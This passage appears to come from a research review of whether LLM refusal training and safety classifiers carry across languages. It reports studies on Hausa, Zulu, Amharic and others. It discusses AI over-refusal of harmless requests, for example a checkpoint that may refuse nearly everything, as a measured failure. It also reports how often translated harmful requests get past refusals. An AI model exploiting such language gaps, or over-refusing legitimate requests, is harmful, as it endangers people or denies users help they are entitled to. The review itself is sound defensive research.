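By this measure, fine-tuning on all ten languages lowered attack success from 25.3% to 21.8% in the high-resource languages but left it at 19.9% in the low-resource ones. Refusals in the low-resource languages rose from 4.9% to 8.3% of replies, but they mostly replaced irrelevant replies.

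English-only training barely worked in English either, lowering attack success only from 22.4% to 19.4%. In RefusEU, by contrast, English-only training lowered the 8B model's rate in English from 74.71% to 0.94%. An experiment in which the model hardly learns to refuse in the training language provides little evidence about whether refusals reach Hausa.

Lemofouet and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence that weak refusals are closely tied to uneven pretraining. In August 2026, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* described the benefit of English safety training for low-resource languages as heavily disputed.

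### Refusal data in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues used newer models and far more data. They started from 2,000 harmful English requests and used their method of blanks and fillings to produce refusal data in 44 languages, including English. Their supervised fine-tuning mix contained about 208,000 harmful requests with refusals, 201,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general examples to preserve the model's other abilities. If the refusals were spread evenly across languages, Apertus 8B trained on about 4,700 in each. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B trained on a sample of 400,000 examples from the same mix, which would be fewer than 1,000 refusals per language.

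Each fine-tuned model then went through DPO on pairs of its own answers. It answered every harmful request three times, and a request could supply pairs only if the model had both refused and complied. After fine-tuning, Apertus complied so rarely that harmful requests supplied only 5,088 of its 58,272 pairs. The other 91% taught it to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, so for Apertus, DPO mainly served to correct over-refusal.

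The test used the translated HarmBench requests, which come from a different source than the training requests. It covered all 43 non-English training languages and 16 held-out languages.

| Model | 43 training languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

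The starting rates differ, so it helps to compare proportional reductions. If *a* is attack success before training and *a′* after it, the share of the benefit that reached the held-out languages is

$$R = \frac{1 - a'_{\text{held-out}} / a_{\text{held-out}}}{1 - a'_{\text{trained}} / a_{\text{trained}}}$$

This gives 89% for Apertus, 88% for Olmo and 99% for Llama. Attacks on Apertus still succeed twice as often in the held-out languages as in the training languages, but both rates are low.

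The contrast with 2024 is sharpest in Urdu, which both studies tested. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on data that included Urdu, attack success in Urdu rose from 17.8% to 19.0%. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 without any Urdu refusals, it fell from 22.8% to 1.5%. Better pretraining could explain this, but so could better translations or more effective refusal data.

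In the held-out languages, attack success also fell on requests that name local groups, events and institutions, from 13.7% to 0.1% for Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama. Results on these requests are missing for Zulu, and for Olmo after training.

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. After that stage alone, Llama averaged 1.7% over all 60 languages. Even if every training language was at zero, the held-out languages averaged at most about 6%, down from 16.0% at the start. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals in many languages therefore carried over well to other languages, although the failures of English-only fine-tuning in Italian had suggested that it might not.

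Earlier safety training by a model's developer wasn't necessary either. When Neuwinger and colleagues put the base version of Apertus through both stages, the attack success rate averaged 1.5% across all languages, compared with 1.4% for the chat version. They also used two other judge models to check a sample of the replies from Apertus and Llama. By those judges' scores, attack success fell by 6.5 to 17.0 points, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 points by the main judge's.

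### Held-out languages with and without a relative

A held-out language can still be closely related to one in the training data. Bosnian was held out, but the training data included Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language. The average could therefore be good because of languages like Bosnian, even if results were much worse for unrelated ones.

Neuwinger and colleagues don't separate related from unrelated languages, but their rates for individual languages make it possible to do so. Ten of the 16 held-out languages share a branch with at least one training language: Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu and Zulu. Of the six that don't, Basque has no known relatives, Georgian belongs to a small family of its own, Armenian is a separate branch of Indo-European, Irish and Welsh are Celtic, and Hausa is Chadic.

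| Model | Ten with a trained relative, before | After | Six without, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.5% | 2.2% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 2.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 18.1% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

After training, the two groups differ by at most 0.2 points in any of the models. Refusals carried over to languages with no relative in the data. In Llama, attack success in Basque fell from 29.2% to 1.5%, the same final rate as in Urdu.

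Relatedness could still matter a little. All the rates are close to zero, which leaves hardly any room for a related language to make a difference. The groups are also small and the languages within them vary, so a true difference of a point in either direction would fit these results. Olmo's rate fell proportionally more in languages with a relative (82%) than in those without one (67%), although its low starting rates in Armenian, Georgian and Welsh may partly reflect poor command of those languages.

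Very close relatives might be a better test than whole branches. Six held-out languages have a very close relative: Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Luxembourgish and Urdu. They averaged 1.3% for Apertus, 1.5% for Llama and 2.6% for Olmo, which is 0.5 to 1 point lower than the six languages with no relative. Much of that gap is due to Hausa. Without Hausa, the unrelated languages averaged 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.9%, and the gap shrinks to 0.3 points or less, which is too small to base a choice of languages on.

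Hindi was a training language and Urdu wasn't, yet attack success in Urdu ended at or below the rate in Hindi in all three models (1.3% in both for Apertus, 1.5% in Urdu against 1.8% in Hindi for Llama, and 5.2% against 8.2% for Olmo). The Hindi refusals may have helped protect Urdu speakers, but these results alone don't show that they did, since Basque did about as well without a related training language.

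Georgian is the hardest of these cases because it shares neither a family nor a script with any of the 44 languages. Attack success fell from 13.7% to 1.3% in Apertus and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Llama. The Apertus result is more convincing. After training, Apertus refused 5.3% of the harmless Georgian requests that could be scored, while Llama refused none, so unusable replies may explain part of Llama's improvement. Refusal training can evidently lower attack success a great deal in a language even if none of the refusal data is written in its script.

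### Zulu, Hausa and Amharic

The averages hide some weak spots, mostly in African languages.

| Language | In the refusal data? | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
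| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

In Apertus, refusals barely carried over to Zulu, even though the training data included Swahili, another Bantu language. Zulu and Hausa account for most of this model's gap between training and held-out languages. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in the training languages.

Yoruba and Amharic started out much worse than Zulu and Hausa in Apertus and ended up much better. This is the best evidence in the experiment that some low-resource languages need their own refusal data. It also contradicts the most pessimistic interpretation of the Llama 2 results, that translated data doesn't help such languages. But along with the gain in Yoruba, Apertus now refuses 27.3% of harmless Yoruba requests.

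It isn't clear why Apertus did worse in Zulu and Hausa. A lack of text can't be the whole reason, because it did well in several small European languages that were also held out, such as Irish (1.8%), Welsh (1.3%) and Luxembourgish (2.1%). Apertus may have been trained on even less Zulu and Hausa text than Irish, or the result may depend on how closely its internal handling of a language matches that of the languages in the refusal data. The obstacle depends on the model as well as the language, since attack success in Zulu fell by about three quarters in Llama without any Zulu refusals.

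The one clear exception to the general improvement is Amharic in Olmo, where attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the training data included Amharic. Perhaps Olmo could hardly write Amharic at first and so gave few harmful answers. The training data also included helpful answers to harmless requests, and Olmo may have learned to write usable Amharic from these faster than it learned from the refusals when to decline.

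The 23.1% may also rest on very few replies. Neuwinger and colleagues exclude degenerate replies, and they note that for this version of Olmo, fewer than 30 harmful requests got a reply they could score in at least one language, which they don't name. If it is Amharic, the rate could come from as few as 3 harmful answers in 13 replies. Without Amharic, Olmo's average over the training languages would be 2.3% instead of 2.8%.

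Even Zulu and Hausa are far from the hardest cases. Each has tens of millions of speakers, including second-language speakers, and both were among the 60 languages for which Neuwinger and colleagues could generate test requests automatically. The test included no language as obscure as Kamba. For such languages, the only training result is still the discouraging one from 2024.

### How many languages were needed

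Neuwinger and colleagues didn't train any model on only the English part of their data, or on only some of the 44 languages. The protection in Basque and Georgian could therefore come from all 44 languages, from a few of them, or from English alone. If a few are enough, a developer who copied the full design would pay to translate the data into dozens of languages unnecessarily.

The results suggest that English data alone wouldn't have been enough for Olmo. Its earlier refusal training had worked in English, where attack success was only 1.3%, but attacks still succeeded 15.1% of the time in the held-out languages. The new data lowered the held-out rate to 3.3%. Some of that drop could still be due to the new English examples, which included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, so the results don't prove that the other 43 languages caused it.

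Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on other groups' versions of Llama 3.1 8B. These tests are the nearest thing to a comparison with training on fewer languages. One version was a public checkpoint trained on RefusEU, which covers only 12 European languages. Another was trained with MPO, a method that works on the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers across languages. The table shows attack success in MultiJail's nine languages other than English.

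| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| MPO | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Refusal data in 44 languages | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| RefusEU | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

MPO slightly increased attack success, although Lemofouet and colleagues say it had consistently outperformed DPO in its developers' own tests. Surprisingly, the model trained on RefusEU scored 0.0%, giving no harmful answers to 945 requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (315 per language), although RefusEU includes none of these languages. The model trained on 44 languages gave about 16 harmful answers, even though its training data included Bengali and Swahili.

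The amount of refusal data doesn't explain the difference. RefusEU has 34,668 training pairs, and the sample that Neuwinger and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama contained about 40,000 refusals. Judged by attack success alone, concentrating the data in a dozen European languages protected Bengali speakers better than spreading a similar amount over 44 languages, including Bengali.

But RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so the checkpoint may have reached these scores by refusing almost everything. Neuwinger and colleagues report over-refusal for their own models but not for this checkpoint. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge after training their 8B model on all twelve languages, and its scores barely changed in Chinese (51.00 to 50.96) or Korean (46.00 to 45.30). General damage to the model is therefore unlikely, at least in those two languages. The test doesn't show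 whether the model would still answer a harmless question about medication in Bengali, because multiple-choice knowledge questions give it little reason to refuse.

It is also uncertain which model the checkpoint was trained from. Neuwinger and colleagues describe it as trained from the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the published RefusEU experiments began with a version whose refusals had been removed. If it began as the ordinary version, it already resisted about 96% of the harmful requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and training on the European data only had to fix the remaining 4% or so. That improvement would still be useful to a developer, whose own model probably refuses most harmful requests too, but it is much easier to achieve than teaching a model to refuse in Bengali from nothing.

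Running the RefusEU checkpoint on the harmless Bengali and Swahili requests that Neuwinger and colleagues published would show how much of its apparent safety comes from refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their version of Llama refuses 10.6% of these harmless requests in Bengali and 5.6% in Swahili. If the RefusEU checkpoint refuses no more than that, most of the 43 translations were unnecessary for this model, at least for these two languages.

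## What safety classifiers trained on a few languages show

No published study seems to have taught a model to refuse in a few varied languages and then tested it in dozens of others. Researchers have run the equivalent experiment with safety classifiers, which are much easier to train and test. A classifier only labels requests, so there are no off-topic replies to sort out, and no judge model has to understand replies in languages such as Hausa.

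Classifier results are only indirect evidence about refusals. They show whether the ability to recognise harm carries over to other languages. Refusing probably depends on that ability, but refusal training must also change what a model writes. A chatbot may detect that a Zulu request is harmful and still answer it, or decline in unreadable Zulu.

### Choosing 13 languages out of 100

*CREST*, published in December 2025, describes a classifier for 100 languages that was trained on examples in only 13. Bansal and Mishra built it on XLM-R, an encoder model pretrained on 100 languages. To choose the 13, they first machine-translated MultiJail's harmful requests into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, which turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. They averaged these vectors over each request's tokens, then over all the requests in a language, to get one vector per language.

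They then sorted the vectors into eight groups with K-means, which starts with eight provisional centres, assigns each language to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its languages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They took one to three languages from each group for training and tested on 11 others with less text.

| Some languages in the group | Training languages | Held-out test languages |
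|---|---|---|
| French, Italian, Romanian, Basque | Spanish | Galician |
| Dutch, Swedish, Irish, Welsh | English, German | Icelandic, Afrikaans |
| Polish, Latvian, Hungarian, Uzbek | Russian, Czech, Finnish | Slovenian |
| Bengali, Urdu, Telugu, Kannada | Hindi, Tamil | Sinhala, Marathi |
| Japanese, Korean, Lao, Malay | Chinese, Vietnamese | Thai |
| Persian, Hebrew, Turkish, Armenian | Arabic | Pashto, Georgian |
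| Somali, Amharic, Xhosa, Malagasy | Swahili | Hausa |
| Indonesian, Esperanto | Filipino | Javanese |

The groups follow language families only loosely. Malay and Indonesian, which are nearly the same language, ended up in different groups, as did Turkish and Uzbek. Bansal and Mishra used one translation system for the Indic languages and others for the rest, so some languages may look alike partly because the same system translated them.

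The stated reason for having eight groups is also odd. Bansal and Mishra write that inertia was at its maximum there. Inertia is the total squared distance between each language's vector *μ* and the centre *m* of its group:

$$\text{inertia}(k) = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{\ell \in c} \lVert \mu_\ell - m_c \rVert^2$$

Low inertia means tight groups. Inertia is highest when all languages form one group and zero when each language has its own, so choosing the maximum would have produced a single group. Researchers usually look for the point after which adding groups stops lowering inertia by much. Bansal and Mishra may have done this, but the number eight shouldn't be treated as a fact about the world's languages. They also didn't try 13 languages chosen in another way, so their results don't show that the grouping helped the classifier.

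### Scores in the held-out languages

For training, Bansal and Mishra translated about 30,000 labelled English prompts into the other 12 languages. For testing, they translated six English test sets. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall (*R*, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

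If a classifier flags 100 prompts, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 harmful ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 80%.

Four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so every flag is correct and F1 depends only on recall. On those sets, a classifier gets the highest score by flagging everything. If half of the prompts in the other two sets are harmful, a program that labelled every prompt unsafe would average 88.9 over the six sets, which is higher than any of the averages below.

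The larger version of the classifier averaged 86.34 in English and 84.75 in the 11 held-out languages, where its scores ranged from 82.64 in Icelandic to 86.32 in Javanese. It scored 85.04 in Georgian, which shares neither a family nor a script with any training language. In experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, refusals in Georgian also improved without any Georgian refusal data.

The classifier's average scores in English and the held-out languages were almost the same on the four test sets with only harmful prompts (88.7 and 88.4), but differed more on the two that also contain harmless prompts (81.7 and 77.5). It apparently catches about as many harmful prompts in languages it wasn't trained on, but raises more false alarms. A chatbot that used it as a filter would therefore turn away more harmless requests in those languages.

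*CREST* reports that languages in Latin script, such as Galician and Slovenian, had more stable scores across the test sets. Icelandic was an exception, which Bansal and Mishra attribute to its complex word forms breaking into many tokens. The scores hardly support a general advantage for Latin script. For the larger version of the classifier, the six held-out languages in Latin script averaged 84.9 and the five in other scripts averaged 84.6. Slovenian scores also varied about as much across the six test sets (74.36 to 96.53) as scores for Georgian, which has its own script (74.17 to 96.70).

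### Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi

Bansal and Mishra also trained separate classifiers on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each in 15 languages from the Indic group.

| Training language | Family | Resource level in *CREST* | Average F1, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | High | 85.62 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Medium | 84.84 |
| Sindhi | Indo-Aryan | Low | 78.03 |

The group has 12 Indo-Aryan languages and four Dravidian ones, so the Kannada classifier was tested mostly on unrelated languages in other scripts. It still came within 0.8 points of the Hindi classifier. The Sindhi classifier did 7.6 points worse than the Hindi one, even though Sindhi is related to most of the test languages. How well the encoder handles the training language therefore seems to matter more than language family or script. The same may be true in RefusEU, where Latvian and Lithuanian were the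 worst languages to train on.

Kannada shares some features with the Indo-Aryan languages. Like Hindi, it usually puts the verb last, and it has borrowed many words from Sanskrit, although the tokenizer can't match these words across different scripts. With only one language per resource level, the difference could also be due to something else specific to Sindhi.

Flawed Sindhi translations are one candidate, but a second comparison makes them less likely.

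| Test language | Trained on its own data | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.65 | 83.91 |
| Sindhi | 85.59 | 86.11 |

The Sindhi data was good enough to train a classifier for Sindhi but didn't help much with the other languages. Hindi data worked about as well as either language's own data, even in Sindhi, which has a different script. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Kabir and colleagues' Bengali classifier, whose score fell by more than 40 points on average when the script changed. Their task was harder, though, with four labels instead of two, and the F1 scores in *CREST* can be high even when a classifier over-flags a lot.

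### Hindi against Chinese

In another experiment, Bansal and Mishra trained classifiers on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, then tested them in six languages from the Indic group and six from the East and Southeast Asian group. The last two columns, which are not in the original table, separate the test sets with only harmful prompts from the mixed ones.

| Test group | Training data | All six sets | Harmful only | Mixed |
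|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | Chinese | 82.68 | 86.16 | 75.71 |
| Indic | Hindi | 86.26 | 90.97 | 76.84 |
| Indic | Hindi and Chinese | 87.61 | 93.79 | 75.25 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Chinese | 85.83 | 89.17 | 79.15 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi | 85.07 | 88.45 | 78.34 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi and Chinese | 87.36 | 92.53 | 77.00 |

Training in a language from the same group helped by 3.6 points in the Indic languages and 0.8 in the East and Southeast Asian ones. Averaging the two gives 2.2 points and cancels out any general advantage of training on Hindi rather than Chinese. On the mixed sets, the average is 1.0. Both averages may overstate the benefit, because the paper doesn't name the six languages in each group, and Hindi and Chinese may be among them.

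*CREST* attributes Hindi's better results outside its group to richer representations, and Chinese's worse results to features tied to single characters, but doesn't test either explanation. It also treats the high scores after training on both languages as a sign that they complement each other. But the combined classifier did worst on the mixed sets in both groups, so it may just have flagged more prompts of every kind. Combining the languages presumably also doubled the number of examples.

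### Classifiers trained on more languages

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. Bansal and Mishra compared the smallest PolyGuard classifier with the larger one in *CREST*, which is about the same size, in French, Italian and Portuguese. Only the PolyGuard classifier had trained on those languages. It scored 86.59, 85.96 and 85.28, while the CREST classifier scored 86.06, 86.08 and 85.33. Direct training, with roughly five times as many examples in total, added almost nothing to the scores. However, these are easy cases because all three languages are close to Spanish, one of CREST's 13 training languages.

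English data alone is not enough to train a multilingual safety classifier. For *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at Nvidia translated an English safety dataset into eight languages. Nvidia's earlier English-only classifier, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B model, averaged 64.22 across several tests in the nine languages. A version trained on plain translations averaged 81.69. On one of the tests, the English score barely changed (86.26 to 86.58), while the Arabic score rose from 56.53 to 84.09.

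Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages, which nobody has done as systematically with refusals. They tested every version of the classifier in 17 languages, on prompts from their own dataset and PolyGuard.

| Training languages | Added at this step | F1, own prompts | F1, PolyGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 79.13 | 70.71 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.30 | 78.59 |
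| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.79 | 78.66 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 84.95 | 79.00 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.34 | 79.04 |

Training on the first four languages produced almost all of the gain. Going from four languages to twelve added training data in eight of the test languages, but the average on the first test rose by only 1.04 points. Even if the whole increase came from those eight languages, having their own data raised their scores by only 2.2 points on average.

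The first four languages have four different scripts and little in common, so their variety may have mattered more than their number. Four more similar languages, such as English, German, Dutch and French, might have produced much worse results. Joshi and colleagues added languages in only one order, and the larger training sets probably also contained more examples. Chance also affects the scores. When the classifiers labelled chatbot answers instead of prompts, going from four languages to six lowered the score on PolyGuard's test from 73.33 to 71.56. Gaps of under a point, such as the one between Hindi and Kannada, may therefore be due to chance.

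The classifiers in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) have the widest claimed coverage, at 119 languages, but their safety training covered far fewer. The team translated its examples into 15 additional languages, and all languages outside the 13 largest made up less than 6% of the data. For languages without safety training data, the classifiers depend on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining.

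The Qwen Team compared its classifiers with others on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated by hand. The table shows F1 scores, and the last column is the average for 30 languages other than the ten largest in the test.

| Classifier | Safety training data | English | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | English | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | English | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
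| PolyGuard 7B | 17 languages | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Originals and translations into 15 languages | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

At most eight of the 30 languages were in PolyGuard's training data. Even if it scored as high in those eight as in English, its average in the other 22 would be 74, about twice the English-only classifiers' averages. The classifiers have different base models, so not all of this gap comes from the safety data. But the gap is consistent with the comparison in *CultureGuard*, where the classifiers shared a base model.

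More training data in a language didn't always help. Indonesian had the fourth-largest share of Qwen3Guard's training data, but the 8B version scored only 75.3 in Indonesian, its lowest score among the ten largest languages. PolyGuard scored 74.6 without any Indonesian training data. The Indonesian test may have unusual labels, since both classifiers did much better in most other languages.

The Qwen Team lists 119 languages but reports tests on prompts in 40 and on answers in 17. Most of the 119, including many of those with the least text, have no published score.

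### Translated tests and local requests

Most of these tests are translations, which may make transfer look stronger than it is. Bansal and Mishra used the same translation systems for their training data and their tests, so the classifier may have benefited from familiar wording. The requests were also first written in English, and a Hausa speaker might ask for different things and phrase them differently.

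An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how much the resemblance between training and test data can matter. They trained one classifier only on translations and another only on real conversations. On PolyGuard's translated test, the classifier trained on translations scored 84.95 and the other scored 64.69. On a collection of other multilingual tests, they scored about the same, 74.56 and 74.63. The 20-point lead doesn't come from translation alone, because the translated training data and PolyGuard's test also share an English source.

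Bad translations can also make a classifier look worse than it is, if they turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one that keeps its harmful label. This was rare in PolyGuard. When Kumar and colleagues had people label 50 examples per language, the majority labels for the original and the translation almost always matched. But those 16 languages all have good translation systems, so the check is weak evidence about translations into Sindhi.

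Chatbots don't always look less safe when requests are translated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of proprietary models on MultiJail and found 22 more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. That result concerns chatbots' answers, not classifiers, and covers only ten languages.

Results are more mixed on tests built around local harms. On IndicSafe, the larger classifier in *CREST* scored 81.8 in Indic languages and 84.89 on English versions, a fairly small gap. It did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about particular cultures. Its F1 of 56.79 means it caught only about 40% of them, while the smaller version caught 53%. To catch such questions, a classifier apparently needs to know why they are offensive as well as understand the language.

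*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) contains 13,830 prompts approved by native speakers of Southeast Asian languages, and existing classifiers consistently did worse on it than their English results would suggest. Azime and colleagues found that classifiers with better English scores often had larger gaps between their English and African-language scores. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts in African languages, while the other classifiers more often flagged harmless ones.

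The results for Indic languages are more encouraging. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on English and ten Indic languages, using data on generic harms and harms tied to local culture, such as those involving caste. They found that it worked well on six languages it hadn't trained on, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit. All six were also Indic, so the result can't show whether being related to the training languages helped.

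### Using a classifier to train refusals

A classifier could also improve refusals directly by scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If it still worked in languages outside its training data, it would provide better rewards than Shen and colleagues' reward model, which was no better than chance in low-resource languages.

The Qwen Team tried this on Qwen3 4B. When the reward depended only on whether Qwen3Guard labelled the answer safe, the model's refusal rate reached 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing brought the rate down to 5.3%. WildGuard, which wasn't used in training, still rated 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. The Qwen Team doesn't report these results by language, so it's unclear whether the same reward would work in Hausa. If the classifier raises more false alarms in languages it wasn't trained on, as the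 one in *CREST* seems to, the model could learn to over-refuse in those languages.

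## How refusals carry across languages inside a model

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then refuse it. Either step can fail in a new language, and a developer needs to know which one did. A model that can distinguish harmful Amharic requests from harmless ones but answers both may need only a few examples, whereas one that can't distinguish them has a lot to learn about Amharic.

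### A direction that languages share

Both steps leave traces in the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it reads a request. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction *v*. If *h*(*x*) is the list for a request *x*, then

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

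The score *s*(*x*) measures how far a request lies towards the harmful side.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed such directions from translations of the same requests into 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, regardless of the languages' family or script. Interfering with the direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai also weakened refusals in the other languages, so models seem to use a shared direction to refuse. This would explain why refusal training in French can improve refusals in Czech. If both languages use the same direction, training that strengthens its link to refusal should help in both.

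Wang and colleagues argue that refusals still fail in some languages because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The table shows these scores beside the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

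| Language | Separation, Llama 3.1 8B | Complied, Llama 3.1 8B | Separation, Qwen2.5 7B | Complied, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% |

Yoruba doesn't fit this pattern in two of the three models, which separate harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet comply far more often in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B is the only model in which Yoruba has both the poorest separation and the highest compliance (56.6%).

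The Yoruba rates also probably include many useless replies. Wang and colleagues' classifier sorted replies into refusals and compliance, so a garbled reply may well have counted as compliance. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on different requests and removed garbled replies, the model gave harmful answers to only 20.4% of the Yoruba requests. In Korean, which the model writes much better, the two studies' rates are similar (29.2% and 30.7%).

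### Recognised but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended the same dataset to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

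They then computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

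So the models had the information but didn't use it. Aziz and colleagues traced this partly to harmful requests scoring lower in low-resource languages than in English or French. They still scored higher than harmless requests, but fewer reached the range in which a model usually refuses.

A few examples were enough to correct for much of this shift. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations, mostly in high-resource languages, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. While a model generated its reply, they pushed its activations towards refusal if the classifier had flagged the request, and away from refusal if it hadn't. This raised refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages to 67.2% without changing the models' weights, while over-refusal rose only from about 10% to 12.7%.

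The requests that a model still did not refuse show which step failed. The last two columns of the table below combine the published refusal rates with Aziz and colleagues' breakdown of the remaining failures.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Classifier missed the harm | Flagged but still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
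| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures are failures to recognize harm, despite the paper's title. In Qwen, most are failures to act on it, and in Llama the two are about equal. However, the recognition failures are cases where the added classifier missed the harm, and the model itself might do better or worse. A model can also fail to refuse a flagged request simply because it writes the language poorly. Qwen can barely write Amharic, which may be why it refused only 32.2% of harmful Amharic requests even after the adjustment.

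Adjusting the classifier with examples from one low-resource language often helped with the others. For Gemma, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.912 when the examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from another low-resource language. The drop was larger for Qwen (0.843 to 0.792) and much larger for Llama (0.804 to 0.628). A developer might therefore need examples in only a few low-resource languages for a model like Gemma, but would probably need them in each one for Llama.

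### Whether the studies conflict

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* comes to a much bleaker conclusion, that almost none of the English refusal signal reaches Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. It introduces LoDNA, a set of harmful requests that native speakers corrected after machine translation and then rewrote to fit local culture. For each language, it compares the difference between harmful and harmless requests, *r*, with the same difference in English:

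$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. The table shows the results for the plain translations.

| Language | Llama | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
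|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | 1.0% | −0.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | −1.2% | 2.1% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −1.1% | −7.4% |

The culturally adapted requests gave similar results, so local phrasing isn't the main problem.

A small positive value is compatible with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, because the retained signal measures the size of a gap and the AUC measures the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by *d*, then

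$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the gap is 100 points in English and 10 in Twi, a retained signal of 10%. If the Twi scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the AUC is 0.96, which is nearly perfect. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it is 0.76. The model can therefore lose most of the signal and still rank the requests well, although a fixed threshold from English would miss nearly all the harmful ones.

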